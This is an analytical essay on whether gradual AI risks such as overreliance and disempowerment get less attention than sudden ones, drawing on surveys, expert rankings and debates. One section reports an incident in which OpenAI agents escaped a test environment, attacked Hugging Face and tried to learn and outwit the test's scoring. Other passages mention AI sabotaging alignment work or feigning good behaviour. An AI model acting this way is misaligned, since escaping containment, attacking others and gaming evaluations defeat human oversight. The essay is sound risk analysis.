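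People have always believed false things without noticing, and others, such as a husband, a doctor or a political opponent, have often corrected them. AI weakens this protection only if people talk to each other less about what they have heard, or if the friend they turn to asks the same AI.

Severe cases can also produce incidents. Some of Claude's users lost money, ended relationships or got into legal trouble, and a relative or a journalist could report when this happened and to whom. But a story about a man who believes that spies are following him would not represent the whole risk well. Mild potential for distorted beliefs was about twenty times as common as severe potential, and a woman who is told slightly too often that she is right about her sister has no such incident to report.

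Outsiders can still measure much of this without asking people whether they have been misled. Researchers could give an assistant to a randomly chosen group and later compare how accurately people with and without it answer the same factual questions. Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials, interviews with users and research that follows people across many conversations. They have also published the instructions they gave their AI rater, so another company could apply them to its own chatbot. But only the companies hold the conversations, so outsiders can't check a company's count.

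Public sources are easier to study because anyone can count questions, visits and machine-written pages. Researchers can test whether AI makes people's ideas more alike by comparing the ideas of people who use it with those of people who don't, as Dong and Yakura did. To test whether people are losing a common set of facts, researchers could ask a large sample every year what happened in a few well-documented events and see whether the answers differ more over time.

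All these tests work best where someone knows the right answer. A researcher can check whether people know when a hospital closed, but has no established answer to check against when a woman asks whether her sister is manipulating her or how much her career should matter to her. Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates of disempowerment potential in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where such questions are common.

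## Whether attention really favours dramatic AI risks

The public worries more about problems AI is already causing than about extinction, and experts rank several slow risks near the top. The claim that slow risks get less attention than sudden ones therefore does not hold for everyone. It fits institutions better, because AI companies and regulators have written their firmest rules for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

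### What worries the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. In three online experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw five headlines about AI as a catastrophe, others saw five about present problems such as biased decisions and misinformation, and others saw five about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that participants would react to the content and not the tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years and how much it would matter, though not every experiment included all three questions.

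In the last and largest experiment, people in all four groups thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They thought the two would matter about equally if they happened. The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms.

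In the second experiment, however, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and the third experiment did not replicate it. Hoes concludes cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

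People rating a list of risks can give high marks to all of them, but newspapers have limited front-page space and ministries have limited budgets. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what people believe than of which risk gets attention when there is room for only one.

Campaigners who needed to choose one message found something similar. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to act. Extinction came last in every demographic group. The team came from organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had an interest in finding a message that worked. But they also believe the danger of extinction is real and say it moved them to act, so they are less likely to have wanted this result.

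Many people do think an AI catastrophe is likely. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. In it, 53 per cent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 per cent thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for people to control. This is compatible with the experiments, since someone can think extinction likely and still think biased decisions likelier, or expect extinction to take more than ten years.

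The survey evidence is harder to reconcile with the third step of the neglect claim, which holds that attention follows judgements of likelihood. In June 2025, Trippenbach's organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The surveys differ in date and wording, but together they suggest that many people think AI may well destroy humanity and still rank it below several other problems, even though extinction could hardly be a more dramatic risk.

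### Present harms and slow risks

Greater public concern about present harms would not by itself show that people care more about slow risks than sudden ones, because present harms can be of either kind. A fake nude picture of a schoolgirl is an incident, with a date and a victim, while unread files at a benefits office are a present harm with no particular date or victim. A government that no longer needs its citizens would be a slow harm, but most of it is still to come.

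The immediate risks Hoes and Gilardi studied include bias, misinformation and job losses, and they did not sort these by whether each would happen as a distinct event. Even the slower ones can bring an event to mind. A worker who worries that AI will take her job probably pictures the day her manager tells her. There is no such day to picture when workers' share of national income falls, and she could keep her job throughout. Worry about jobs is therefore weak evidence of worry about gradual disempowerment, although it might lead people to support some of the same policies.

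The concern about children seems to have grown out of particular cases. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and the international summit of 2023, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. They cite the death of one young man, Adam Raine, as an example of the availability heuristic. They add that people respond most to what they can connect with their own lives, and any parent can imagine losing a child.

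This is the best evidence that an individual case can raise concern about AI, though the stories may not have caused the rise in searches. The harm in such a case can also be slow, because a person may come to depend on a chatbot over months. But people may draw too narrow a lesson, as they may from a lawsuit over one unread file. For example, a father who reads about a suicide may check his daughter's phone but never ask whether he has begun to leave his own decisions to a chatbot.

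### What experts rank highest

For a decade, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers what they expect from the technology. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, reports its 2023 survey, in which more than half of respondents thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern. The group repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 83 per cent of respondents now had that level of concern about AI making false information easier to spread, and 77 per cent about the manipulation of public opinion. The figures were around 70 per cent for authoritarian control, inequality and dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, but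 only 46 per cent for a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

These researchers, at least, don't seem to reserve their concern for dramatic risks. But only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. False information is also a familiar problem, so a researcher may be sure it deserves concern and still think that a rogue AI, though less likely, would be far worse.

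The survey's most quoted figure mixes slow and sudden risks. Asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the typical researcher said 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. A researcher who expects a takeover and one who expects people to lose influence over fifty years could both give that answer. Shortening it to "a 10 per cent chance of extinction" leaves out the slow risk. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk when asked an open-ended question about their main concern.

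*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed ranking. It is based on a survey of 272 experts in AI risk, run between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks, and the experts estimated how much harm each of the ones they knew well would do by 2030, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). All could also name up to three risks from the full list that concerned them most.

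| Risk | Average severity | Experts naming it a top concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 26.8% |
| Competition between AI developers | 3.49 | outside the top five |
| Power concentrated in a few hands | 3.47 | 23.5% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | outside the top five |
| Disinformation and influence campaigns | outside the top five | 22.1% |
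| Loss of consensus reality | outside the top five | 21.6% |

Both lists mix sudden and slow risks. A cyberattack is sudden, but power could become concentrated over decades, and the loss of consensus reality, or shared facts, is a form of epistemic degradation. The differences in severity among the top five are too small to matter. The experts separated the risks more clearly when they estimated the chance of catastrophic harm within five years, which they put at about 21 per cent for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 per cent for concentrated power and 13 per cent for false information. Experts in a subject tend to give higher probabilities of disaster than people with a good record in forecasting, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, so the order of the risks is more useful than the percentages.

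The claim that people neglect slow risks fits worst for "overreliance and unsafe use", which should be its best example. This risk covers people who trust AI too much or come to depend on it, as the clerks at the benefits office did. One expert wrote that it "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". It ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity but 8th for concern. If people neglected slow risks because they were hard to bring to mind, we would expect it to rank lower for concern than for severity.

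Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. One is salience, or how readily a risk comes to mind. Only people who claimed expertise in overreliance rated its severity, but everyone could name it as a concern. People outside the field may think of it because they use chatbots every day or have read about lawyers who submitted invented court cases. If so, salience has drawn attention to a slow risk. The other explanation is that the experts cared about something the severity scale left out. The data are public, so someone could check whether specialists in overreliance named it as a top concern as often as everyone else did. If they did, the second explanation would be more likely.

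### How a five-year horizon treats slow harm

There are good reasons to doubt the scale. It defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm in one of eight other areas, such as privacy and democratic norms. It included harms that nobody can count, but it had no category for lost skill or judgement. Saeri and colleagues think experts may have concentrated on the harms that were easiest to quantify. They also accept that a security disaster may be easier to picture becoming catastrophic than a gradual social change, which could have skewed the ratings.

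The five-year horizon matters more. Suppose poor decisions by staff who trust AI too much cost the world $5 billion in the first year, and the cost grows by 25 per cent a year. The total after five years is about $41 billion, well short of a catastrophe on this scale. After fifteen years it is about $548 billion. If a catastrophic cyberattack has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once is about 5 per cent over five years and 14 per cent over fifteen. Extending the horizon from five years to fifteen therefore makes the attack about three times as likely and the slow harm about thirteen times as large.

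Few costs grow by a quarter every year for fifteen years, and Saeri and colleagues had a sensible reason to stop at 2030, since the experts would have had to speculate much more about 2040. But that horizon leaves out the later years, when a slow risk would do most of its harm. One expert chose loss of human agency as a top concern because it would be "highly neglected over the next 5 years", even though those years might offer the only chance to prevent the worst outcomes. A severity rating that stops in 2030 doesn't count the later harm that early action might prevent.

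Researchers also tend to hear about the risks they ask about. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. That number is probably higher because the interviews were about that subject. The answers also don't fit neatly into either the slow or the dramatic category, because the interviewees expected AI to turn gradually from an assistant into an independent developer of new AI but disagreed about whether an explosive change would follow.

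### Which risks create a duty to act

Governments took up extinction, the most dramatic AI risk, before any such disaster had happened. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that placed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how societies judge such risks, recounts that the subject had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street by the time the British government held its AI Safety Summit that November. *Nature*'s editors complained that it was drawing attention away from the harm AI was already doing. The lack of a past incident cannot by itself have kept slow risks off the agenda, because extinction from AI had no past incident either.

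Attention favours sudden risks most clearly in the rules for AI. Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test new models for and the safeguards they promise to add if a model's test results cross a preset threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that could speed up its own improvement. An earlier version also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI decided to handle that through its other policies. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. It also asks them to look for other risks to society, but they have much more freedom in deciding what those are.

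A risk on these lists can still be slow. People could lose control of AI a little at a time, and a campaign of manipulation could run for years. But a company meets its duties mainly by testing a model, and a test would not have found the problem at the benefits office. The software that drafted decisions could have been the same in the tenth year as in the first, but the staff had changed, and so had the number of files each of them approved. Gradual disempowerment depends even less on any one model, because it comes from how many companies and ministries replace people, and no developer decides that alone.

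Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards built into a model cannot fix concentrated power and inequality, which are matters for competition policy, labour protection and government. Slow risks may therefore get attention from people who don't think of themselves as working on AI risk. For example, a labour ministry that studies wages is working on part of the problem, but someone reading only safety frameworks would miss that work.

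Nobody seems to have measured how research money or staff are split between slow and sudden AI risks. The claim that funders favour sudden risks therefore relies on impressions, and on guesses such as Kulveit's about how few economists took gradual disempowerment seriously.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, fears about rogue AI gained the concrete example they had lacked, when some OpenAI agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could break into computer systems. It invited METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to investigate. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports their findings that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages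 and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test and to outwit it.

Attention moved quickly, and other developers disclosed similar incidents. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace should slow. Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

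Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that for most of the previous two years, people who predicted a catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument, and attention had gone mostly to AI's economic promise and economic risks. If that is right, an incident moved public debate towards sudden risks more in two months than years of argument had, as the neglect claim would lead us to expect.

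But other things happened in the same weeks. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, which its president suggested might mark the start of human-level AI, and Coxon's resignation was a story in its own right. People may also have changed their minds for a good reason. Events in July confirmed the prediction that hundreds of agents could coordinate an attack without the knowledge of the people running the test. Someone who became more worried on learning this was using evidence and did not need a mental shortcut.

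It is unclear how far expert opinion moved. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34 per cent had preferred a slower pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a faster one. The questions and respondents differed between the two surveys, so the break-in may explain only part of the gap, or none of it.

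The incident could have drawn attention to weak human checks as well as to rogue agents, since the people in charge of the test did not know what was happening. To some extent it did, because the independent evaluators Amodei proposed would be a better check. But they would examine the most advanced models at a few companies, and the break-in gave nobody a new reason to find out how many files the staff of a benefits office still read.

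### Memory and its rivals

The availability heuristic does not easily explain a preference for dramatic risks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), has pointed out that nobody remembers a human extinction either. By that reasoning, the heuristic should lead people to neglect extinction, the most dramatic risk, and the message test found that lack of response.

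The usual reply is that fiction supplies the missing images. Trippenbach and colleagues mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* and *Ex Machina* as films that help people picture a loss of control. A specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the vivid stories in books on superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but don't make it "where the greatest risk lies". Slow risks appear in fiction too. In *WALL-E* (2008), people on a spaceship have let machines do everything for so long that they can barely stand. But the film shows the end of this decline and skips the centuries in which each small convenience seemed reasonable.

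Fiction may also do less than memory to make a risk feel real. Trippenbach and colleagues think films about AI have made takeover seem like something for superheroes to deal with. They contrast this with *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that did affect opinion and policy. Its audience had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War, so the film reminded them of something real. On this view, people can easily picture an AI takeover but find it hard to believe in one. That would explain why the YouGov respondents could call extinction likely and yet, judging from other surveys, worry about something else.

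For companies and regulators, there are at least four rival explanations, and each accounts for something that memory does not.

Ease of testing helps explain why safety frameworks include biological weapons, although no one has yet caused an epidemic with AI's help. A developer can ask a model questions about pathogens before release and compare its answers with an expert's. Learning whether customers' employees had stopped thinking for themselves would take years and require the customers' cooperation. But ease of testing can't be the only reason, because researchers can measure persuasion in an experiment, and OpenAI still dropped it from its framework. The EU's list of risks also includes loss of control, which is hard to test for.

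Legal liability, like memory, favours dramatic harms, because a court, like a journalist, needs a date, a victim and a cause. Hugging Face, for example, knows who attacked it and when. An applicant wrongly refused a benefit would have to show that she was entitled to it, that the software had made the clerk careless, and that the developer, not the office, was to blame for that carelessness. One expert whom Saeri and colleagues consulted thought lawsuits were the biggest danger that misinformation posed to AI companies, but added that companies often pay no substantial penalty for it. A developer that expects to be sued over one kind of harm and not another has a reason to work on the first, even if it remembers both well.

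Responsibility is especially diffuse for slow risks. The developer can say that the office misused its software, the office can say that it followed the rules, and the clerk can say that she had too many files. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which so many people share responsibility that no one takes it. Their experts gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, but disagreed about overreliance. One thought that firms that buy AI would be to blame, since they can ignore effective safeguards and have reasons to.

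That expert's remark also points to companies' incentives. A business that makes its staff read every draft loses some of the savings it bought the software for. A developer that slows down to make its models safer bears the cost alone, while everyone benefits, including its competitors. Saeri and colleagues think this is why the people most responsible for AI risks have the least reason to act on them. But Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they depend on each other's agreement, and that any of them could simply stop.

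Incentives separate slow risks from sudden ones less neatly than the other explanations do, because competition also discourages companies from spending money on preventing cyberattacks. The difference may be that an attack by a company's own agents embarrasses it, and possibly brings a lawsuit, within days, whereas a customer's growing dependence on its product is good for sales for at least several years.

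Overreliance offers a rough way to compare these explanations with the one based on memory. By late 2025 it had memorable cases, including lawyers' invented citations and suicides that the press had linked to chatbots, and experts ranked it 8th among their concerns. If memorable cases decided which risks get a threshold, overreliance should have had one, but it was neither among the three dangers that OpenAI's framework tracked nor among the four that the EU code names. Biological weapons made with AI's help appear on both lists, though they had caused no incident. Two cases can't settle the question, and the framework designers may simply have thought an epidemic would be worse. Lawmakers can also respond to a suicide in other ways, such as rules for chatbots that children use. But for the people who write safety frameworks, a risk seems to need a test and a responsible party more than it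 needs a memorable case.

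## Whether giving slow risks less attention is a mistake

Companies and regulators have written their firmest rules for sudden AI risks. That is a mistake only if slow risks deserve more attention than they get. The main argument against giving them more is that people can correct a slow change while it is under way, but may get no second chance after an AI takeover.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that people start slowly losing influence to AI in a way that would become permanent unless corrected, and a 3 per cent chance of a takeover that nobody could reverse. If people have an 80 per cent chance of correcting the slow change in time, the chance that it leads to permanent loss is 2 per cent (0.10 × 0.20), and the takeover is the bigger danger. If their chance of correcting it is only 50 per cent, the chance of permanent loss is 5 per cent, and the slow change is the bigger danger.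 The two dangers are equal when the chance of correction is 70 per cent, because 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03.

More generally, if the slow risk is *g* before any correction and the sudden one is *s*, the sudden risk is greater when the chance of correction is above 1 − *s*/*g*. With a slow risk of 10 per cent and a takeover risk of 1 per cent, that threshold is 90 per cent. Nobody has reliable values for any of these numbers. But two people who agreed on both *g* and *s* could still disagree about which risk was greater if only one of them trusted institutions to notice and fix problems.

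A bigger risk doesn't always deserve more work, since it may be harder to reduce. If a research programme raised the chance that people would correct a slow change from 50 to 60 per cent, it would cut the slow risk from 5 to 4 per cent. The same money might cut the takeover risk from 3 to 2.7 per cent. But if people would almost certainly correct the slow change anyway, the programme would reduce the risk very little.

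### The case for waiting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are the best-known defenders of the view that AI will change society slowly enough for people to adapt. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on a paper he wrote with Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that the effects will be slow because companies have to build products around a new AI capability, change how their staff work and satisfy regulators before it can affect the economy. These delays give workers, courts and legislators time to see what is going wrong.

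They also argue that governments often target the wrong things when they act on harms that haven't happened yet. In the 1990s, the American government feared that encryption would help criminals, so it restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The feared harm was crime, which happens in separate incidents, but a government could misjudge a slow harm just as badly.

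The researcher Tom Davidson applies the point to priorities in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He argues that early work on AI takeovers and AI-assisted coups is urgent because by the time one becomes apparent, it may be too late, and powerful people or systems will be pushing to complete it. A slow loss of influence would happen openly, so people would understand it much better once it had begun, and they could use more capable AI to respond. He concludes that most of the work on it can wait.

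Narayanan and Kapoor do not go that far, and they think that if they are right about AI, the slower social harms matter more than the catastrophic ones. A review of their essay in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that their case against early regulation does not extend to laws on the harms of today's AI, such as misinformation and lost jobs. Their argument therefore supports patience about predicted harms but attention to current ones, so it gives the benefits office no reason to wait.

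### When the means of correction wear away

A slow change may leave less time to respond than "slow" suggests. In *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that "gradual" means gradual compared with an overnight takeover. He cites a summary by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, in which the whole process could take five to ten years. Mowshowitz thinks people could lose any realistic way back even sooner, well before the worst harm arrived. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, adds that a technology can change the world slowly and still be unlike anything before it, so a slow start doesn't show that the old ways of adapting will work.

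A more serious reply is that slow change can remove the means of correcting it. Suppose the benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month, and a clerk who reads every file can decide 100 of them. At first the office has 100 clerks, so if the software turned out to be unfair, the manager could switch it off and the staff could handle every application. Ten years later the office has 25 clerks, who could decide only 2,500 applications a month without the software. If it took a year to hire and train 75 more, 90,000 people would be waiting by then. A manager who learned that the software got 3 per cent of cases wrong might reasonably keep it, preferring 300 wrong decisions a month to a backlog that grew by 7,500.

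*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem in general terms. An organisation can keep the legal authority and physical means to stop a system but still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. The paper's test is whether people could take a task back in practice. They have a better chance if they keep a separate fallback system, retain staff who know the work and rehearse taking over. In the benefits office, that might mean paying for 15 more clerks than the software requires and switching the software off for a week every year. But a manager who wanted to save money would probably cut those clerks first.

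Competition makes it even harder to go back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that once armed forces rely on AI, a country that removed it would be at the mercy of rivals that had not. Its government would therefore keep the systems even if it no longer controlled them well. The benefits office has no rivals, so it could at least choose to accept the delay.

When a person takes advice from a chatbot, her own doubt is a safeguard that can wear away. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concludes from a theoretical model that a system that can only talk gains power over events as fast as its user stops second-guessing it, and that the system's answers determine how fast that happens. A developer might check before launch that no single answer could do much harm, but that check assumes the user still questions the answers, and after a year of good advice she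 may no longer do so.

Kapoor and Narayanan want officials to prepare for AI's risks by making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it, but they call the American government's record on this "underwhelming". They blame the growing number of people who can block decisions and the procedures that have built up over decades. They wrote this about AI-assisted attacks, but slow risks would need the same ordinary policymaking, probably with less public pressure to act.

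Leaving the work until later also assumes that somebody will be ready to do it. Someone who puts the chance of correction at 80 per cent may be counting on researchers, inspectors and trained staff who will exist only if people pay attention now. Mowshowitz accepts that asking a trustworthy, very capable AI how to keep people in control "could work", but he would not rely on it, because some steps can't be undone and others need years of preparation. Even a successful correction would come too late for applicants who had lost their homes after a wrong refusal.

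### Whether people would fight back

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that scenarios of gradual catastrophe leave out the people who would resist it. The scenarios Jedlička examined, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, rely on feedback, in which a change produces effects that act back on it. Feedback can reinforce a change, as when companies use their growing wealth to win laws that make them wealthier. It can also dampen a change, as when layoffs provoke strikes that make further layoffs harder. Jedlička argues that these scenarios include only reinforcing feedback, and so describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition.

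Jedlička can point to many historical counterexamples. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. People have already resisted AI through hunger strikes, attempts to spoil training data, and a strike by American screenwriters in 2023. Many workers whose jobs AI now threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. Responses will also differ between countries. Jedlička thinks the European Union's stronger protection for workers might help it absorb the shock, so he doubts that any loss of influence would be the same everywhere.

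He adds that a prediction can defeat itself. Fear of advanced AI, for example, could drive people to restrict it before it arrives. A prediction can also fulfil itself, as when customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička calls a break in social life caused by the expectation of powerful AI a "social singularity".

The complaint is somewhat overstated, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, as Jedlička himself notes. But they may assume too easily that companies and automated security forces would defeat it. A reader made a similar point under the paper's online announcement, asking what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to end a trend that was ruining nearly everyone.

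Kulveit's favourite comparison is the British monarchy. The government does many things in the King's name, but he has little say in them, and people in general could end up in the same position. A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replied that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after he too had defied Parliament. Later monarchs, who knew what had happened to those kings, gave up their remaining power more peacefully. On this reading, AI would have to seize some countries by force before others surrendered without a fight, so gradual disempowerment would begin with a sudden takeover.

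Resistance has often worked because somebody needed the people resisting. The screenwriters won limits on studios' use of AI when studios could not make television without writers. Mowshowitz expects that kind of pressure to disappear, along with the threat of physical rebellion, once the people in charge no longer need anyone's work.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives this a mathematical form, treating people and an AI as two sides in a bargain. People's leverage can protect them only while the share of resources the AI would lose without them, plus the share it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share they need to be no worse off than before AI. Suppose they need 20 per cent of everything the economy produces. If the AI would lose 15 per cent without their work and another 10 per cent in a conflict, the total is 25 per cent and they are safe. If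 it later would lose only 5 per cent without their work, the total falls to 15 per cent and they are no longer safe. According to the paper, people would stay safe even without this leverage if laws still bound the AI. The model also treats AI as a party with wants of its own, which many people would dispute.

If leverage shrinks in this way, resistance would work best in the early years, when people have the least reason to resist. It would also be stronger against some harms than others. Screenwriters knew they stood to lose, and they had a union. People don't strike over unread files, and a woman who is slightly too sure that her sister is manipulating her has nothing to protest. Jedlička's argument is therefore much stronger for lost jobs than for weaker human checks or a decline in shared knowledge.

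He doesn't promise that resistance would end well either. He writes that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was meant to remove, and that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. Strikes and riots would at least supply the missing incidents, with specific dates and identifiable people. Slow risks would then get attention, though whether it came in time would depend on how many clerks were left.

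### Whether well-behaved AI would be enough

Some researchers think the slow risk and the sudden one are mostly the same problem, which is alignment. AI systems are aligned, in the usual sense, if they reliably do what the people they work for want. These researchers argue that if developers achieve this, everyone will have a capable and honest adviser whose warnings will keep them from gradually losing control. If developers fail, a sudden takeover is the more urgent worry. They conclude that alignment is the best thing to work on in either case.

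Davidson adds that a middle state, in which AI is somewhat unreliable but not treacherous, probably wouldn't last. Developers would have millions of AI researchers work on the problem for years while people were slowly losing influence. If the systems were honest enough to make progress, each generation would be better aligned than the last. Otherwise they might sabotage the work, which leads back to a takeover. He allows for exceptions, since an AI that cared only about its reward might neither help nor sabotage, and companies might learn to build truthful AI but still sell flattering AI because customers preferred it.

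He also thinks people would keep their economic power. Even if nobody earned a wage, human owners would still receive the profits, AI could invest the money for them, and governments could tax whatever income the AI systems kept. After a couple of days with the paper, he guessed that everyone losing power despite successful alignment is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

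Kulveit replied under the post that much depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that an AI does what its developer wants, the danger remains, because a ministry's AI would serve the ministry, and human officials would approve decisions that none of them had really made. The AI could instead serve one person, such as the president, but that would turn a republic into something close to a dictatorship. If "aligned" means that an AI does whatever humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, aligned AI would solve the problem by definition. Davidson asked why officials who saw this coming wouldn't change the system's goals.

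Honest advisers can still leave all their clients worse off. Suppose two insurers each earn £10 million a year while both pay people to check refused claims. If only one drops the checks, it earns £12 million and its rival earns £3 million. If both drop them, each earns £6 million. Each company asks its own AI what to do, and each AI truthfully answers that the company will earn more without the checks, whatever its rival does. If both follow this advice, each earns £4 million less than before, and nobody checks the refused claims. Kulveit and colleagues have this sort of pressure in mind when they say that aligning individual systems is "not sufficient".

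The same advisers could draft an agreement to keep the checks, and a regulator could enforce it. Davidson expects the leaders of a few governments and AI companies to manage something similar, because there are few of them and they deal with each other repeatedly. Mowshowitz doubts it. If countries can't agree to slow AI development, he doesn't see how they would agree to limit AI use, when every company and official gains a little by using more.

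One of the paper's authors, commenting on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, was not certain that aligned AI would fail to solve such problems. The author thought the answer depends on whether people find it easier or harder to cooperate as everyone gets smarter together. The author imagined several small states in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a peace, or they might find cleverer ways to threaten each other. AI is not yet capable enough to test this, though researchers could try weaker versions of the test with today's systems.

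Economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but that societies rarely unite like this and AI systems in rival countries probably wouldn't either. He expects checks and balances to continue. Mowshowitz replies that the paper never assumes AI systems act together, and that constant competition and quarrels among people have done little to protect monkeys.

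Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. Because people are often selfish and incompetent, he thinks keeping control could be a grave mistake if a trustworthy AI would use it better. Someone who agreed would see a shrinking human role as progress. But they would need strong evidence that the AI was trustworthy, and if they were wrong, they might be unable to take back control.

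Davidson's view still includes a large slow risk. He finds it much more convincing that a small elite would keep its power while everyone else lost theirs, and he thinks this could happen through markets and competition without anyone seizing power, so no event would mark the loss. His argument is a good reason to study who gains control as well as who loses it, but it does not show that alignment research alone would be enough.

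### What would count against the claim

The remaining objection is that no evidence could refute the warning, so it can't help a minister decide what to do. Someone who believes in gradual disempowerment can treat falling wages as the loss itself and rising wages as a temporary gain before it. They can take public calm as a sign that people haven't noticed the problem, and public anger as a sign that they have begun to. If clerks in the benefits office rarely override the software, the believer can conclude that they have stopped checking it, and if overrides are common, that the software is getting worse.

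A comment on Davidson's post reports that someone called the idea "indefinite pessimism". The reply compares it to chess, where nobody can say which moves a master will use to beat a beginner, only that the master will win. But people can trust that prediction because masters have beaten beginners in many recorded games, and there is no such record of societies that stopped needing their people.

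Warnings of a takeover have a similar weakness, because a believer can explain an AI's good behaviour as pretence. But researchers can at least test whether AI systems deceive people. Anyone who warns of a slow risk should be able to name some results that would change their mind, and there are at least three places to look for them.

One is whether organisations reverse course after finding that they have delegated too much. Someone who thinks such decisions are hard to reverse could predict that, of 100 organisations that discover serious faults in their decision-making software, fewer than ten will return the decisions to people within two years. If 60 did so at modest cost, she would be wrong, and the example above should use a higher chance of correction. If only three did, Davidson would have less reason to leave work on slow risks until later.

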